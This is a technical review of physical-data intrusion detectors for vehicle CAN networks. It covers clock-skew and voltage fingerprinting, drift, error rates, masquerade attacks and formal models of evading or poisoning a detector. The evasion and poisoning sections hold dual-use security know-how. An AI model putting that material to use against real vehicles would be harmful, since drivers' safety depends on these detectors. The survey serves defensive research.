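# Machine-learned intrusion detection from physical data in vehicles: attacks on the detector and defences

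## Vehicle networks, physical data and the ways a detector can fail

An intrusion detection system, or detector, is a device or program that watches a vehicle's internal computer network for signs of a break-in. Some detectors use physical measurements: the timing and voltage of electrical signals, the speed and engine revolutions that messages report, or the motion and power use of the vehicle itself. A physical-property detector learns from examples how these measurements behave in a healthy vehicle and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. Engineers turned to physical evidence because receivers on the most common vehicle network cannot check who sent a message. Learning also makes the detector vulnerable, because an attacker who understands the learned model can try to stay within its limits, corrupt it, or set off its alarms on purpose.

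### ECUs and the CAN bus

The computers on the network are called electronic control units (ECUs). Each controls a part of the vehicle, such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, count 70 to 100 ECUs in a modern vehicle. The units depend on one another for data. For example, the dashboard unit cannot show the speed until another unit sends it.

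Most of the electronic control units (ECUs) that matter for driving share a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Bosch released in 1986. The bus is a pair of wires. An ECU sends a 0 by driving the two wires to different voltages, and the wires return to a 1 when no ECU is driving them. If one ECU sends a 0 while another sends a 1, every ECU reads a 0.

*CANMentor* (2026), a recent detector proposal, describes the standard message format, which consists mainly of an 11-bit identifier and up to eight bytes of data. The identifier shows what the message is about, such as wheel speed or a temperature. It also sets the priority. When ECUs start sending at the same moment, the message with the lowest identifier always goes first. Each ECU puts its identifier on the wires bit by bit and reads the wires as it sends, and it withdraws if it sends a 1 but reads a 0. For example, identifiers 15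 and 16 are 00000001111 and 00000010000 in binary. Their first six bits agree, but at the seventh, 16 has a 1 and 15 has a 0, so the ECU sending 16 withdraws and the other message continues undamaged.

A CAN message does not name its sender. The manufacturer assigns identifiers to ECUs at the design stage, and normally each identifier belongs to only one ECU, but the protocol has no mechanism to stop another ECU from using it, as Murvay, Berdich and Groza point out in *Physical Layer Intrusion Detection and Localization on CAN bus*. Every ECU also receives every message on the bus. An intruder who controls a single ECU can therefore read all the traffic and send messages with any identifier.

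### The masquerade attack

Intruders reach an ECU remotely, for example through Bluetooth or a cellular link, or physically through the diagnostic port. In *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, Cho and Shin distinguish three attacks an intruder can then carry out, two of which are fabrication and suspension. In a fabrication attack, the compromised ECU sends false messages under another unit's identifier while the real unit keeps sending. In a suspension attack, a unit's messages stop. Both change how often an identifier appears on the bus, so a simple frequency monitor detects them.

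In a masquerade attack, the legitimate sender stops transmitting and a compromised ECU sends messages under that sender's identifier at the usual rate. Counting messages therefore reveals nothing unusual, although the sender has changed and the contents may be false. The choice between fabrication and masquerade can determine whether an attack works. Cho and Shin recount that in the remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee, the car's collision-prevention system switched itself off under fabrication but stayed on under masquerade.

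*Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) still uses much the same definition a decade later, but some test data do not match it. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) notes that two widely available data sets include attacks labelled as spoofing or masquerade in which the real sender never stops. The message rate then rises, so a frequency monitor can detect the attack. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch true masquerades.

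### Why manufacturers add detectors

A cryptographic proof of origin in every message would be the obvious remedy, but *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, gives three obstacles. Many ECUs have too little processing power to compute and check a proof for every message. A message also holds only 64 bits of data, and AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software standard, suggests using 24 of them for authentication, which leaves 40 for the content. Spreading the proof over additional messages adds traffic to the bus.

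Keys are the harder problem. If a group of ECUs shares one key, any compromised member can impersonate all the others. If each pair of ECUs has its own key, a sender may have to transmit the same message several times, which defeats the purpose of a broadcast network. Cho and Shin add that an attacker who fully controls an ECU can read the keys from its memory. Serag and colleagues found that most of the root causes of CAN's insecurity recur in the successors they examined, so in their view moving to a newer bus would not solve the problem either.

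A detector avoids much of this because it listens on the bus, needs no change to the other ECUs and adds no traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore consider detectors more practical than the alternatives. Regulation also favours detection. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a United Nations rule on vehicle approval, covers cyber security, and a clause reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework requires manufacturers to "detect and respond to possible cyber security attacks". The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance* by the security supplier VicOne. The clause does not prescribe a technique, so it explains demand for detection in general but not for physical-property detectors in particular.

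### Three kinds of physical data

Because a message does not identify the ECU that sent it, the first place to look for that identity is the signal itself. Murvay and colleagues attribute the voltage differences between ECUs to small variations in how their components are made, including the transceiver, the chip that connects an ECU to the wires. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) reports that these differences are on the order of millivolts, in a signal of about two volts.

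Timing is a second way to identify a sender. Each ECU keeps time with its own quartz crystal, and Cho and Shin cite a possible deviation of 2,400 milliseconds over 24 hours, or about 28 parts per million. For a message due every 20 milliseconds, this is roughly half a microsecond per message, which is hard to see in one interval but adds up to about half a millisecond after a thousand messages. The small, stable difference in speed between two clocks is called clock skew, and a set of features that a detector uses to recognise a sender is called a fingerprint.

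An ordinary CAN controller can supply arrival times, so Murvay and colleagues count them as traffic data, whereas Serag and colleagues group them with voltage as physical characteristics. Measuring voltage requires sampling hardware. Voltage looks harder to imitate than timing, because software can change when an ECU sends but cannot change its transistors. However, the ECUs share the wires, and the voltage rises when several drive them at once. This happens in every normal message, during the contest over priority and again when receivers acknowledge the message. A voltage reading therefore describes one sender only if the detector samples at the right moment and nobody interferes.

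Other detectors use the physical quantities that messages carry, such as speed, engine revolutions, steering angle and brake pressure. *Phantom of the Masquerade* computes its features from decoded message contents, and *ATHENA* (2025) builds on the physical characteristics of vehicle systems. The physical quantities in a vehicle are mechanically linked. In a given gear, wheel speed and engine revolutions rise and fall together, so a false value for one contradicts the other. This approach can detect a compromised ECU that no fingerprint can expose. If an attacker takes over the brake ECU and makes it report false values under its own identifier, the sender is genuine, and Serag and colleagues observe that only a comparison with the rest of the vehicle reveals that the values are false.

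The same reviewers consider fully modelling a vehicle a difficult problem with many variables. Manufacturers also keep their message formats private, so researchers often have to work out which bits hold a value such as speed before they can begin. Because every reading arrives over the bus, an attacker who controls enough senders could in principle supply false readings that are consistent with each other.

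Accelerometers, vibration sensors and current meters measure what the vehicle does, even when its network messages are false, so a detector can compare the commanded motion with the observed motion. An attacker who can only write to the network cannot alter these readings unless they also travel over it. But normal behaviour varies more in these readings, because road surface, load and weather all affect how a vehicle shakes and how much power it draws.

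### Training, threshold and retraining

Engineers train a detector on recordings they believe to be free of attacks, sometimes with labelled attacks added. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) makes the usual distinction between supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in examples without them. Fingerprint detectors can use a message's identifier as the label for the signal that carried it, because each identifier normally belongs to one ECU. But if an impostor's message gets into the training data unnoticed, its label will be false.

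The trained model gives each new measurement x a score s(x) that measures how far x deviates from the patterns learned in training. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

Some detectors add up evidence over time, as Cho and Shin's timing detector does with a cumulative sum. A common form is C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + e(t) − k), where e(t) is the latest deviation and k is an allowance for ordinary scatter. Random errors cancel out, so C stays near zero. A small, persistent deviation pushes C up until it crosses the alarm limit, even if no single measurement looks suspicious.

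Normal behaviour also changes over time with temperature, ageing, load or software updates. This is known as drift, and voltage fingerprints are subject to it because they vary with the environment. A detector with a fixed model will eventually mistake drift for an attack. In *Efficient Voltage-based Intrusion Detection for in-Vehicle Networks*, Iosif, Popa and Groza therefore call for a classifier that can be updated, which can be done by retraining it continuously or at intervals. But the new training data come from the bus, where an attacker may be transmitting. Serag and colleagues identify unsecured updates of voltage profiles as an opening for an attacker to manipulate those profiles.

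### Counting errors

Researchers score a detector by comparing its alarms with the truth, usually message by message. The standard measures are these:

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack messages that raise an alarm.
- The false alarm rate is the share of normal messages that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real attack.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

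Even a small false alarm rate can produce many false alarms on a busy network. Suppose a bus carries 2,000 messages a second, about half its capacity at the usual 500 kilobits a second if every message is full. A detector that judges each message separately and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would raise two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour. To raise only one an hour, it would need a rate of about 0.000014 per cent.

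If a masquerade attack within that hour lasts ten seconds and replaces a message that appears 50 times a second, it produces 500 attack messages. With a detection rate of 99 per cent, the detector catches 495 of them but also raises some 7,200 false alarms over the hour. Precision is about 6 per cent and F1 about 0.12. On a data set that is half attack and half normal, the same detector has a precision of 99.9 per cent and an F1 of 0.99, because attacks make up a much larger share of the messages. The voltage detector *vProfile* has a reported precision and recall above 99.99 per cent on two production vehicles, but the precision figure carries over to daily driving only if attacks are as common there as in the test.

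The frequency of false alarms also depends on how many messages each decision covers. Cho and Shin report a false alarm rate of 0.055 per cent. On the bus in the example, this would mean about one false alarm a second if the detector made a decision on every message, or one every minute and a half if it made one per hundred messages. Waiting for several alarms in a row also helps, but less than multiplying their probabilities would suggest, because conditions such as a cold morning can distort consecutive measurements.

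### How an attacker can degrade a detector

The simplest failure is a missed attack, in which a false message passes without an alarm. An attacker may instead try to cause false alarms. If warnings arrive all day, drivers and fleet operators start ignoring them or switch the detector off, and a real attack can then go unnoticed. False alarms do more direct damage when the detector acts on its own findings. Serag and colleagues describe designs that destroy a suspicious message while it is still being transmitted. In such a design, a false alarm destroys a genuine message, perhaps one from the brakes.

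The least familiar failure is blaming the wrong ECU. Cho and Shin argue in *Viden* that identifying the attacking unit is essential for forensics, isolation and security patches. If a detector correctly reports an attack but identifies a healthy ECU as the source, investigators will examine the wrong unit, and any automatic isolation will disable that unit and leave the compromised one connected.

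An attacker can cause these failures through evasion or poisoning. In evasion, the attacker shapes the attack so that a trained detector scores it below the threshold, without changing the model. The best-known form is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the detector learns. The resulting model stays faulty, even after the attacker stops, until someone retrains it on clean data. Evasion is possible against any detector with a threshold, but poisoning requires access to the training data. If the detector retrains during use, the attacker can get that access through the bus.

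An attacker's success depends on knowledge and capability, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its training data, a grey-box attacker knows part of them, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A black-box attacker can still build a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it and hope that the example transfers, meaning that it also works on the real detector. These levels are harder to apply to vehicles because an attacker may see some kinds of data and not others. Anyone on the bus can read the message contents from which some detectors learn, but an ordinary ECU receives finished messages and cannot see their voltages. Voltage fingerprints are also specific to each car, so an attacker who studies another car of the same model should learn less about the target's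 fingerprints than about its message contents.

Serag and colleagues group the attackers in the literature into three types by capability. The first can only send valid messages through an unaltered CAN controller. The second can control individual bits on the wires. The third and most powerful has physical access and purpose-built equipment, and can shape the electrical signal. They warn that some defences appear effective only because their designers assumed a weaker attacker, so a success rate means little unless the type of attacker is also stated.

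### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these detectors differ in how much of the real situation they include. Measurement studies record clocks and voltages across temperatures, hours and vehicles, often with no attacker present. They show how distinct and steady fingerprints are, and therefore how tight a threshold can be. Theoretical studies make assumptions about the detector and attacker and derive limits, such as how much false data an attacker needs to shift a model by a given amount. These limits apply to a vehicle only to the extent that the assumptions hold for it.

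Hardware experiments put an attacker, a detector and real electrical signals on the same bus, either on a test bench or in a car. They give the most direct evidence that an attack is physically possible, though rarely on more than a few vehicles. Recorded traffic is cheaper and lets researchers compare many models on the same data. But changing a value in a recording does not prove that an ECU could have produced that signal at that moment, and the recorded car cannot react to the change. Good recordings of masquerade attacks are also scarce. *ATHENA* describes a lack of high-quality data until Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States released its ROAD data set.

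In experiments with robots, drones and simulated platoons (lines of vehicles that follow one another under automatic control), a false reading changes how the machine moves, and that movement changes the next reading. But these machines are simpler than a car or exist only in software. Reviews compare results across all these settings and can identify what nobody has tested, but including a weak experiment in a review does not make its evidence stronger.

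## Measurements of timing and voltage fingerprints and their drift

A fingerprint helps a detector only if ECUs differ from one another by more than each varies over time. Researchers test this by comparing messages from the same ECU with messages from different ones. They usually record healthy vehicles that are not under attack, so the results do not show how hard it would be for an attacker to copy a fingerprint.

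### Estimating clock skew from arrival times

Cho and Shin's timing detector of 2016 exploits the fact that ECUs send most messages at fixed intervals. Cho (2018), in *From Attack to Defense*, sets out the derivation. If an ECU is due to send a message every T seconds, the i-th message reaches the detector at

a(i) = iT + O(i) + d(i) + n(i)

where O(i) is the offset that the sender's clock has built up, d(i) is the delay on the network and n(i) is the error in the detector's own timestamp. The detector has no access to true time and treats its own clock as correct, so every skew it measures is relative to that clock.

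It works through the messages in batches of N, which Cho and Shin set at 20. For batch k it predicts the arrival times from the average interval μ in the previous batch, and averages the differences between prediction and measurement:

O[k] = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (a(i) − a(1) − (i − 1)μ[k−1]), summed from i = 2 to N

The absolute value of this average goes into a running total, Oacc[k] = Oacc[k−1] + |O[k]|. With a constant skew the total grows along a straight line, and the detector fits that line as

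Oacc[k] = S[k] × t[k] + e[k]

Here t is the elapsed time, the slope S is the estimated skew, and e is the difference between the measurement and the line.

The fitting method, recursive least squares, updates the slope S after each batch without storing earlier batches. The update is S[k] = S[k−1] + G[k]e[k], with gain G[k] = P[k−1]t[k] / (λ + t[k]²P[k−1]). P measures how uncertain the slope still is. The forgetting factor λ, set at 0.9995, gives old batches slightly less weight than new ones.

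To spot a lasting change in e, the detector applies the cumulative sum introduced earlier in both directions, using the usual mean m and standard deviation σ of the error:

L⁺ = max(0, L⁺ + (e − m)/σ − κ)

L⁻ = max(0, L⁻ − (e − m)/σ − κ)

The first grows when the offset builds up faster than the line predicts, and the second grows when it builds up more slowly. The detector raises an alarm when either exceeds 5. The allowance κ was also 5 in the experiments. To keep an attack from shifting the baseline, the detector updates m and σ only with errors less than three standard deviations from the mean.

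In a bench test, Cho and Shin connected three Arduino computers to a CAN bus and measured a clock skew of 13.4 parts per million (ppm) for one and 27.2 ppm for another, each sending a message every 50 milliseconds. One ppm is one microsecond per second, so after 250 seconds the second computer's accumulated clock offset had reached about 6.8 milliseconds. The first computer then began sending the second one's message in its place. Apart from a delay of about a millisecond at the handover, the intervals between messages looked normal, because a difference of 13.8 ppm changes a 50-millisecond interval by only 0.7 microseconds.

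The accumulated offset, however, now falls another 13.8 microseconds behind the prediction with each one-second batch. If σ is 10 microseconds and m is zero, and we ignore the handover delay and the small adjustments of the fit, the error after four seconds is 5.52 standard deviations and L⁻ rises to 0.52. L⁻ reaches 2.42 after five seconds and 5.70 after six, which triggers the alarm. The new slope also matches that of the first computer's other messages, which suggests that this computer is the attacker.

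### How distinct the clocks are

Cho and Shin found clock skews between 78 and 266 ppm for four ECUs in a 2013 Honda Accord. In traffic recorded from a 2010 Dodge Ram, four ECUs had skews between 24.5 and 352 ppm. The range was wider in a 2010 Toyota Camry, but two of its ECUs had skews of 345 and 334 ppm, close enough for the detector to mistake one for the other.

For pairs of ECUs with similar skews, they added a second check on short-term offsets. A momentary change in an ECU's workload or temperature shifts the offsets of all its messages together, so two messages from the same ECU should have correlated offsets. In the Camry, the correlation was 0.986 for two messages from one ECU and 0.033 for messages from the two ECUs with similar skews. With this check added, the detector caught every simulated attack on the Accord without a false alarm, compared with a false-alarm rate of 0.055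 per cent using the slope alone.

That result is based on 30 minutes of traffic, about 2.25 million messages, into which Cho and Shin inserted 300 intrusions of each type. In their separate live test of a masquerade, they switched the receiving computer from one genuine ECU's message to another's and treated the second as the impostor. This fairly tests whether the detector notices a change of clock. Half an hour of data from one car is little evidence of whether the clocks would still look the same the following winter.

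Some of the skews are also surprisingly large. The Camry's highest was 460 ppm, while Cho and Shin cite a possible deviation of about 28 ppm for a quartz clock. The running total adds absolute values, so random timing errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. The slope therefore probably reflects irregular sending as well as clock speed. It can still identify an ECU whose irregularity is characteristic, but a change in software or bus traffic could then alter the fingerprint even if the crystal stayed the same.

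A later detector, *ClockIDS*, also builds its fingerprints from clock skew. It uses the empirical rule (nearly all normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean) and dynamic time warping, which compares two curves that may be stretched in time relative to each other.

In *ECUPrint*, Popa, Groza and colleagues ran the broadest test of skew as a fingerprint, recording more than eight million messages from nine cars and a tractor. They divided the measured time between two messages by the scheduled time, so a ratio of 1.00009 means a skew of 90 ppm. A single skew value was often not enough to tell senders apart. Two ECUs in a Dacia Logan differed by only 1 ppm, or 60 microseconds per minute. In a Ford Fiesta, the skew estimate for some messages depended on which part of the recording they used.

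Other cars had the opposite problem, with one ECU appearing to have several clocks. Two messages from the same ECU in a Ford Kuga gave skews of −44 and +2,180 ppm. Popa and colleagues suspect that this ECU is a gateway, which forwards messages from another network with their original timing. They also found that a reliable estimate can take more than a hundred messages, because low-priority messages often have to wait for the bus. They consider skew good for identifying ECUs over a long recording, but poor for judging individual messages as they arrive and unusable for messages that an ECU sends only when something happens.

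### Why voltages differ

The voltage on the bus depends on the transceiver that produces it. Cho and Shin describe the circuit in *Viden*. To send a 0, the transceiver switches on two transistors, one on each side of the bus, and current flows from its supply through the first transistor, the bus and the second transistor to ground. A switched-on transistor behaves like a small resistor. The two sides also contain a diode each, and the bus itself has a resistance of about 60 ohms. The voltage between the wires is then roughly

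V = (Vs − Vd) × R / (R + r₁ + r₂)

where Vs is the supply voltage, Vd the voltage lost in the diodes, R the resistance of the bus, and r₁ and r₂ the resistances of the transistors.

With illustrative values of 5 volts for the supply, 1.4 volts for the diodes and 48 ohms for the two transistors together, V is 2.00 volts. A transceiver whose transistors have one ohm less produces 2.02 volts, and this difference of about 19 millivolts is a fingerprint. But raising the first transceiver's supply by 50 millivolts raises its output by 28 millivolts, which is more than the difference between the two transceivers. Because V depends on both the supply voltage and the properties of the transistors, their effects cannot be separated from a single reading.

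Cho names supply voltage, ground voltage and resistance as sources of the differences between ECUs. According to Popa and colleagues, the cable and the other ECUs along it also affect the signal, so a fingerprint is specific to an ECU at its position on a particular bus. Many detectors measure both the steady voltage and the edges, the brief rise and fall at either end of a 0, which add information about how quickly the transistors switch.

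### Voltage detectors compared

Murvay and Groza published the first voltage fingerprints for CAN in 2014. Their method worked on a bus running at 10 kilobits a second, fifty times slower than a typical car's, and needed two billion samples a second. According to *vProfile*, on two sets of ten transceivers it wrongly rejected an average of 3.1 per cent of genuine signals and wrongly accepted an average of 6.0 per cent of foreign ones. The false acceptance rate had a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points, so some transceivers must have been far harder to tell apart than the average suggests.

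Later designs tried to work at full bus speed with cheaper hardware. The table compares Viden with VoltageIDS, by Choi and colleagues; Scission, by Kneib and Huth; EASI, by Kneib, Schell and Huth; and vProfile. The details of VoltageIDS, Scission and EASI come from descriptions in *vProfile* and in the work of Popa and colleagues. The samples per bit are calculated for a 500 kbit/s bus.

| Detector | Samples per second | Samples per bit | Features and classifier | Reported tests |
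|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viden (2017) | 50 thousand | 0.1 | Distribution of the voltages on each wire; profile updated by recursive least squares | Test bench and two cars; 0.2% false identifications |
| VoltageIDS (2018) | 250 million | 500 | Up to 60 statistics of the rising edge, steady 0 and falling edge; linear support vector machine | Arduino boards, Hyundai Sonata and Kia Soul |
| Scission (2018) | 20 million | 40 | Selected statistics of the same parts of the signal; logistic regression | Fiat 500 and Porsche Panamera, six ECUs each |
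| EASI (2020) | As few as 2 million | 4 | Features of the signal's edges | Oscilloscope recordings at 8-bit resolution |
| vProfile (2021) | 10 million | 20 | Raw samples of one rising and one falling edge; Mahalanobis distance | Truck and one undisclosed vehicle; precision and recall above 99.99% |

A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, and logistic regression estimates the probability that a signal belongs to each sender. Both need labelled examples of every ECU. The two accuracy figures in the table measure different things. Viden identifies the ECU responsible after another detector raises an alarm, and its 0.2 per cent is the share of those identifications that are wrong. The vProfile figures come from deciding whether each message is an attack.

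Cho and Shin's Viden can sample so slowly because it uses the distribution of scattered voltage readings from many messages, not the shape of individual bits. It first discards readings taken while receivers acknowledge a message, which it recognises using a voltage threshold learned for each identifier. Because it samples slowly, Viden needs several attack messages before it can identify their sender.

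Detectors with faster sampling can classify a single message, but the processing may take too long. An earlier method by Choi and colleagues needed 1.02 milliseconds to extract its 17 features, during which two more messages pass on an average half-loaded bus. *vProfile* skips feature extraction and compares the raw samples of the first suitable rising and falling edge with the average for each ECU.

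How it measures the distance makes a large difference. The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance treats every sample alike, but samples on an edge vary much more from message to message than samples on the flat part of the signal, and they say less about the sender. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new set of samples, μ is the ECU's average, and the matrix Σ records how much each sample varies and which samples vary together. A deviation counts for little where the signal is normally unsteady and for a lot where it is normally stable. On the undisclosed vehicle, the change from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance reduced the false alarms in a test on about 340,000 genuine messages from 38,813 to one.

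The near-perfect scores depend on a margin added to the detector's threshold, which was chosen to give the best score on the test data. In one test, an ECU left out of training posed as the ECU with the most similar voltage. With the best margin, the detector caught all of the impostor's messages. Widening the margin just enough to remove the last false alarm lowered F1 to 0.84 on the truck and 0.62 on the other vehicle. Precision was then 100 per cent, so the detector missed about 27 and 56 per cent of those messages, respectively. An engineer who has to set the margin before the car leaves the factory could not count on choosing the best value.

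Lowering the sampling rate reduces this room further. At 2.5 million samples a second, the scores stayed above 0.999 on both vehicles, but on the truck this required reducing the margin from 25 to 1. None of these tests involved an attacker on the bus. Instead, software created the impostors by assigning another ECU's address to genuine messages.

### Ten vehicles and 54 ECUs

Studies of only two or three cars can't rule out that their ECUs happened to be easy to tell apart. Popa and colleagues measured 54 ECUs with an oscilloscope at 500 million samples a second. They took four features from the signal: mean voltage, maximum voltage, bit duration, and the time the signal stays on its plateau. The last two depend on the sender's clock as well as its transceiver.

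With any single feature, the fingerprints of some ECUs overlapped. Mean and maximum voltage did not fully separate the ECUs in the Honda Civic, the Ford Kuga and the tractor. Combining all four features removed nearly all the overlaps, and most of the rest were between ECUs in different vehicles. A detector in one car can ignore these, because it only has to separate the few ECUs on its own bus. They matter for Popa and colleagues' main intended use, checking at inspections whether a car still has its original ECUs, for example when a thief has given it another vehicle's identification number.

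Timing and voltage can also each distinguish ECUs that are similar on the other measure. The two Dacia ECUs with almost identical skews had mean voltages about 70 millivolts apart. In the Civic, one ECU resembled two others in voltage but had a distinct skew.

The total of 54 ECUs is uncertain because Popa and colleagues, as they state, inferred 33 of them from how the fingerprints clustered. The other 21 are in four vehicles with separate evidence. The tractor's messages carry a sender address, and wiring diagrams name the ECUs of the Fiesta, the Kuga and the Dacia Duster. If two ECUs in the remaining vehicles had nearly identical fingerprints, they would have counted as one and the overlap would not have shown up. The agreement between timing and voltage makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

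### Drift over an hour, a temperature range and years

Popa and colleagues measured two of their cars again after an hour of driving. In the Ford Fiesta, the mean voltages had risen by 10 to 20 millivolts. In the Honda Civic, most had shifted by about 40 millivolts and one by 59, well beyond the researchers' separation threshold of 20 millivolts. One ECU's voltage in the Civic fell while the others rose. The researchers suspect that the charging battery raised the supply voltage, but this does not explain the fall. Because the direction of the drift differs even within one car, they consider it infeasible in general to predict the drift and correct for it.

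The clock skews also shifted towards higher values in both cars. Part of this could be due to the recording device's own clock slowing, but that would shift all the skews equally. The shifts were unequal, so at least some of the senders' clocks must have changed.

Tests on the *vProfile* truck were meant to separate the effects of temperature and supply voltage. In the temperature test, the truck idled while its alternator held the battery within 0.03 volts of 13.6. A model was trained on messages recorded with the engine computer between −5 and 0 °C, then tested on messages recorded between 0 and 25 °C. It raised four false alarms in about 5.8 million messages, which at 2,000 messages a second would be about five an hour. All four occurred above 20 °C, and they disappeared once the training data included a recording made at 20 °C.

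The distances used to make those decisions changed more than the alarms indicate, growing with temperature for all five ECUs and sharply for two. The other three may have stayed cooler, but this cannot be checked because only the engine computer's temperature was measured. The measurements also stop at 25 °C, far below the temperatures an ECU near a hot engine must withstand.

Supply voltage had less effect. With the engine off, lights and air conditioning lowered the battery voltage from 12.61 to 12.54 volts, and starting the engine raised it to 13.60. The model, trained with the accessories off, raised no false alarms in 840,625 messages. This was a weak test, because the truck drew too much current for the adjustable power supply needed for a controlled experiment. Over five trials within an hour, the signals also moved steadily away from a model trained on the first trial, although the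 vehicle's measured temperature stayed within half a degree of 28.4 °C. The cause was not established, but the suggested explanation is that the wiring had warmed up.

The results from the truck and the Civic seem to differ on how serious drift is. The truck was stationary, while the Civic was driven for an hour, and different transceivers may react differently. The two tests also measured drift differently. A shift in mean voltage causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the normal scatter plus the detector's margin, so with a generous margin, considerable drift can occur without causing false alarms. But the test with the excluded ECU showed that a generous margin also makes the detector accept an unknown device with a similar voltage.

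The largest gap in these measurements is the effect of ageing. Popa and colleagues write that they could not run a study over one or several years. Repeated measurements at annual inspections would fill this gap. They would also suit the group's application, because a garage can measure every car under similar conditions, whereas a detector on the road has to work both on a cold morning and after three hours on a motorway.

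### Updating the fingerprint

Most voltage detectors need retraining because drift within an hour can be as large as the difference between two ECUs. The drift is also unpredictable, and widening the threshold to absorb it weakens detection. Training on a wide variety of conditions, as with the truck, reduces the problem when those conditions recur, but it cannot cover a replaced transceiver or the effects of ten years' wear.

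VoltageIDS and Scission fit their classifiers to a fixed set of examples. Cho and Shin criticise this kind of batch learning because the model cannot adapt between training sessions. SIMPLE, another voltage detector, instead compensates for temperature.

Viden and the timing detector update themselves continuously by recursive least squares. With the timing detector's forgetting factor of 0.9995, the weight of a batch halves after about 1,390 more batches. This takes 23 minutes for a message sent every 50 milliseconds and about nine minutes for one sent every 20 milliseconds. The detector can adapt as an engine warms up but still detects a sudden change of sender. Any change that is slow enough becomes part of the fingerprint, whatever its cause.

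*vProfile* offers an optional update in which every measurement counts equally. The new average is μ(n) = μ(n−1) + (x(n) − μ(n−1))/n, and the matrix Σ changes in a similar way. Each new message therefore changes the average less as n grows. If an ECU's voltage jumps by 40 millivolts after 10,000 messages, the average moves by only 3.6 millivolts over the next 1,000 messages, whereas an average with a forgetting factor of 0.9995 would move by about 16. For this reason, the thesis recommends training a new model once n reaches a set limit.

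Unlike its average, the detector's threshold can rise but never fall in an update. For each ECU, the detector stores the largest distance it has accepted as genuine, so one unusual but genuine message leaves it more permissive until the next full training.

Since then researchers have looked for features that depend less on the state of the transceiver. Serag and colleagues cite CAN-SQUARE (2021), which locates ECUs along the cable to within decimetres, and CAN-LOC (2023), which uses voltage signals to find where an intruder has connected. Weather does not change an ECU's position, but it might still affect the signals used to measure it. Liu and colleagues, who compared 53 vehicle detectors of all types in 2025, still list stability, efficiency and feasibility as problems in putting such systems into practice. The best reported accuracy was already above 99.99 per cent in 2021, which left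 little room for improvement. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, but the drift measurements behind those scores cover hours of operation in a few vehicles.

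## Formal models of evading and poisoning a detector

A threshold wide enough to absorb drift also lets an attacker do some things undetected. To work out how much, researchers write the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises some quantity under set constraints. The results apply to a vehicle only to the extent that those constraints match it.

### Evasion as constrained optimisation

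Suppose x is the set of measurements that an undisguised attack would produce, and δ is the change the attacker adds to it to evade the detector. With the score s and threshold τ introduced earlier, the attacker needs

s(x + δ) ≤ τ

As well as getting a low score from the detector, an attack message must remain valid, so each value must fit its field and any counter or checksum must be correct. The values must also make physical sense together, and the attack must keep its effect. If the aim is to report a speed of zero while the car is moving, lowering the score by moving the reported speed towards the true speed defeats that aim.

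Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, put the physical condition into mathematical form for power grids and water plants. Their attacker controls some of the sensors and adds a change Δ to their readings M, so as to maximise the error of the detector's model. The readings obey linear relations, which the matrix Φ collects in the equation ΦM = b. The true readings already satisfy this equation, so the altered readings M + Δ satisfy it exactly when

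ΦΔ = 0

In one example, a meter measures a current that then splits into two branches, each with its own meter. An attacker who adds 2 amperes to one branch's reading and 1 ampere to the other's must also add 3 amperes to the total, or a simple plausibility check will expose the change.

An attacker who alters an image can usually change every pixel independently, but an attacker who compromises r sensors with n independent relations between them can make only r − n independent changes. For the three meters, which have one relation between them, that leaves two. In a car that stays in one gear, an attacker who controls the senders of both engine speed and wheel speed can only raise or lower the two values in proportion. An attacker who controls just one of them cannot change its value beyond the check's noise tolerance without breaking the relation. Li and colleagues argue that in practice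 an attacker can always find a valid change, but their method assumes more compromised sensors than independent relations.

The changes that remain are also less effective. In a two-sensor example from *ConAML*, the model's error is 2x² + 2y² and the readings must satisfy 2x + y = 2. At the point (0.4, 1.2), the error rises by 5.06 per unit of change in the steepest direction, but by only 3.58 along the permitted line.

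Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read the uncompromised sensors and must finish the calculation before the next measurement. Their method therefore looks for one change that works for many plausible values of the missing readings. When the attacker also had no access to the model, the search took 132 to 210 milliseconds on the grid data, well within the two to four seconds between readings in a traditional grid control system. Many CAN messages repeat every 10 or 20 milliseconds, so an attacker in a car would have to prepare the changes in advance.

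The water-treatment results show how much the physical limits hinder the attacker. The detector was 97.2 per cent accurate before the attack. The table gives its accuracy under attack and the size of the false change (the square root of the sum of its squared components) with two, five and seven compromised flow sensors.

| Attacker | Detection accuracy | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, no physical limits | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3.24, 2.85, 4.31 |
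| Full knowledge, physical limits | 0%, 0%, 2% | 0.74, 0.75, 1.05 |
| All readings but not the model, physical limits | 0%, 53%, 89% | 0.52, 0.47, 0.84 |
| Neither the model nor the other readings, physical limits | 1.3%, 2.3%, 1.1% | 0.31, 0.34, 0.41 |

For an attacker with full knowledge, the physical limits cut the size of the change to about a quarter but hardly raised the chance of detection. On the grid data, they reduced the size by less: 38 per cent with ten compromised sensors and 12 per cent with fifteen. The physical limits therefore restrict the damage an attacker can do more than they reduce the chance of escaping detection.

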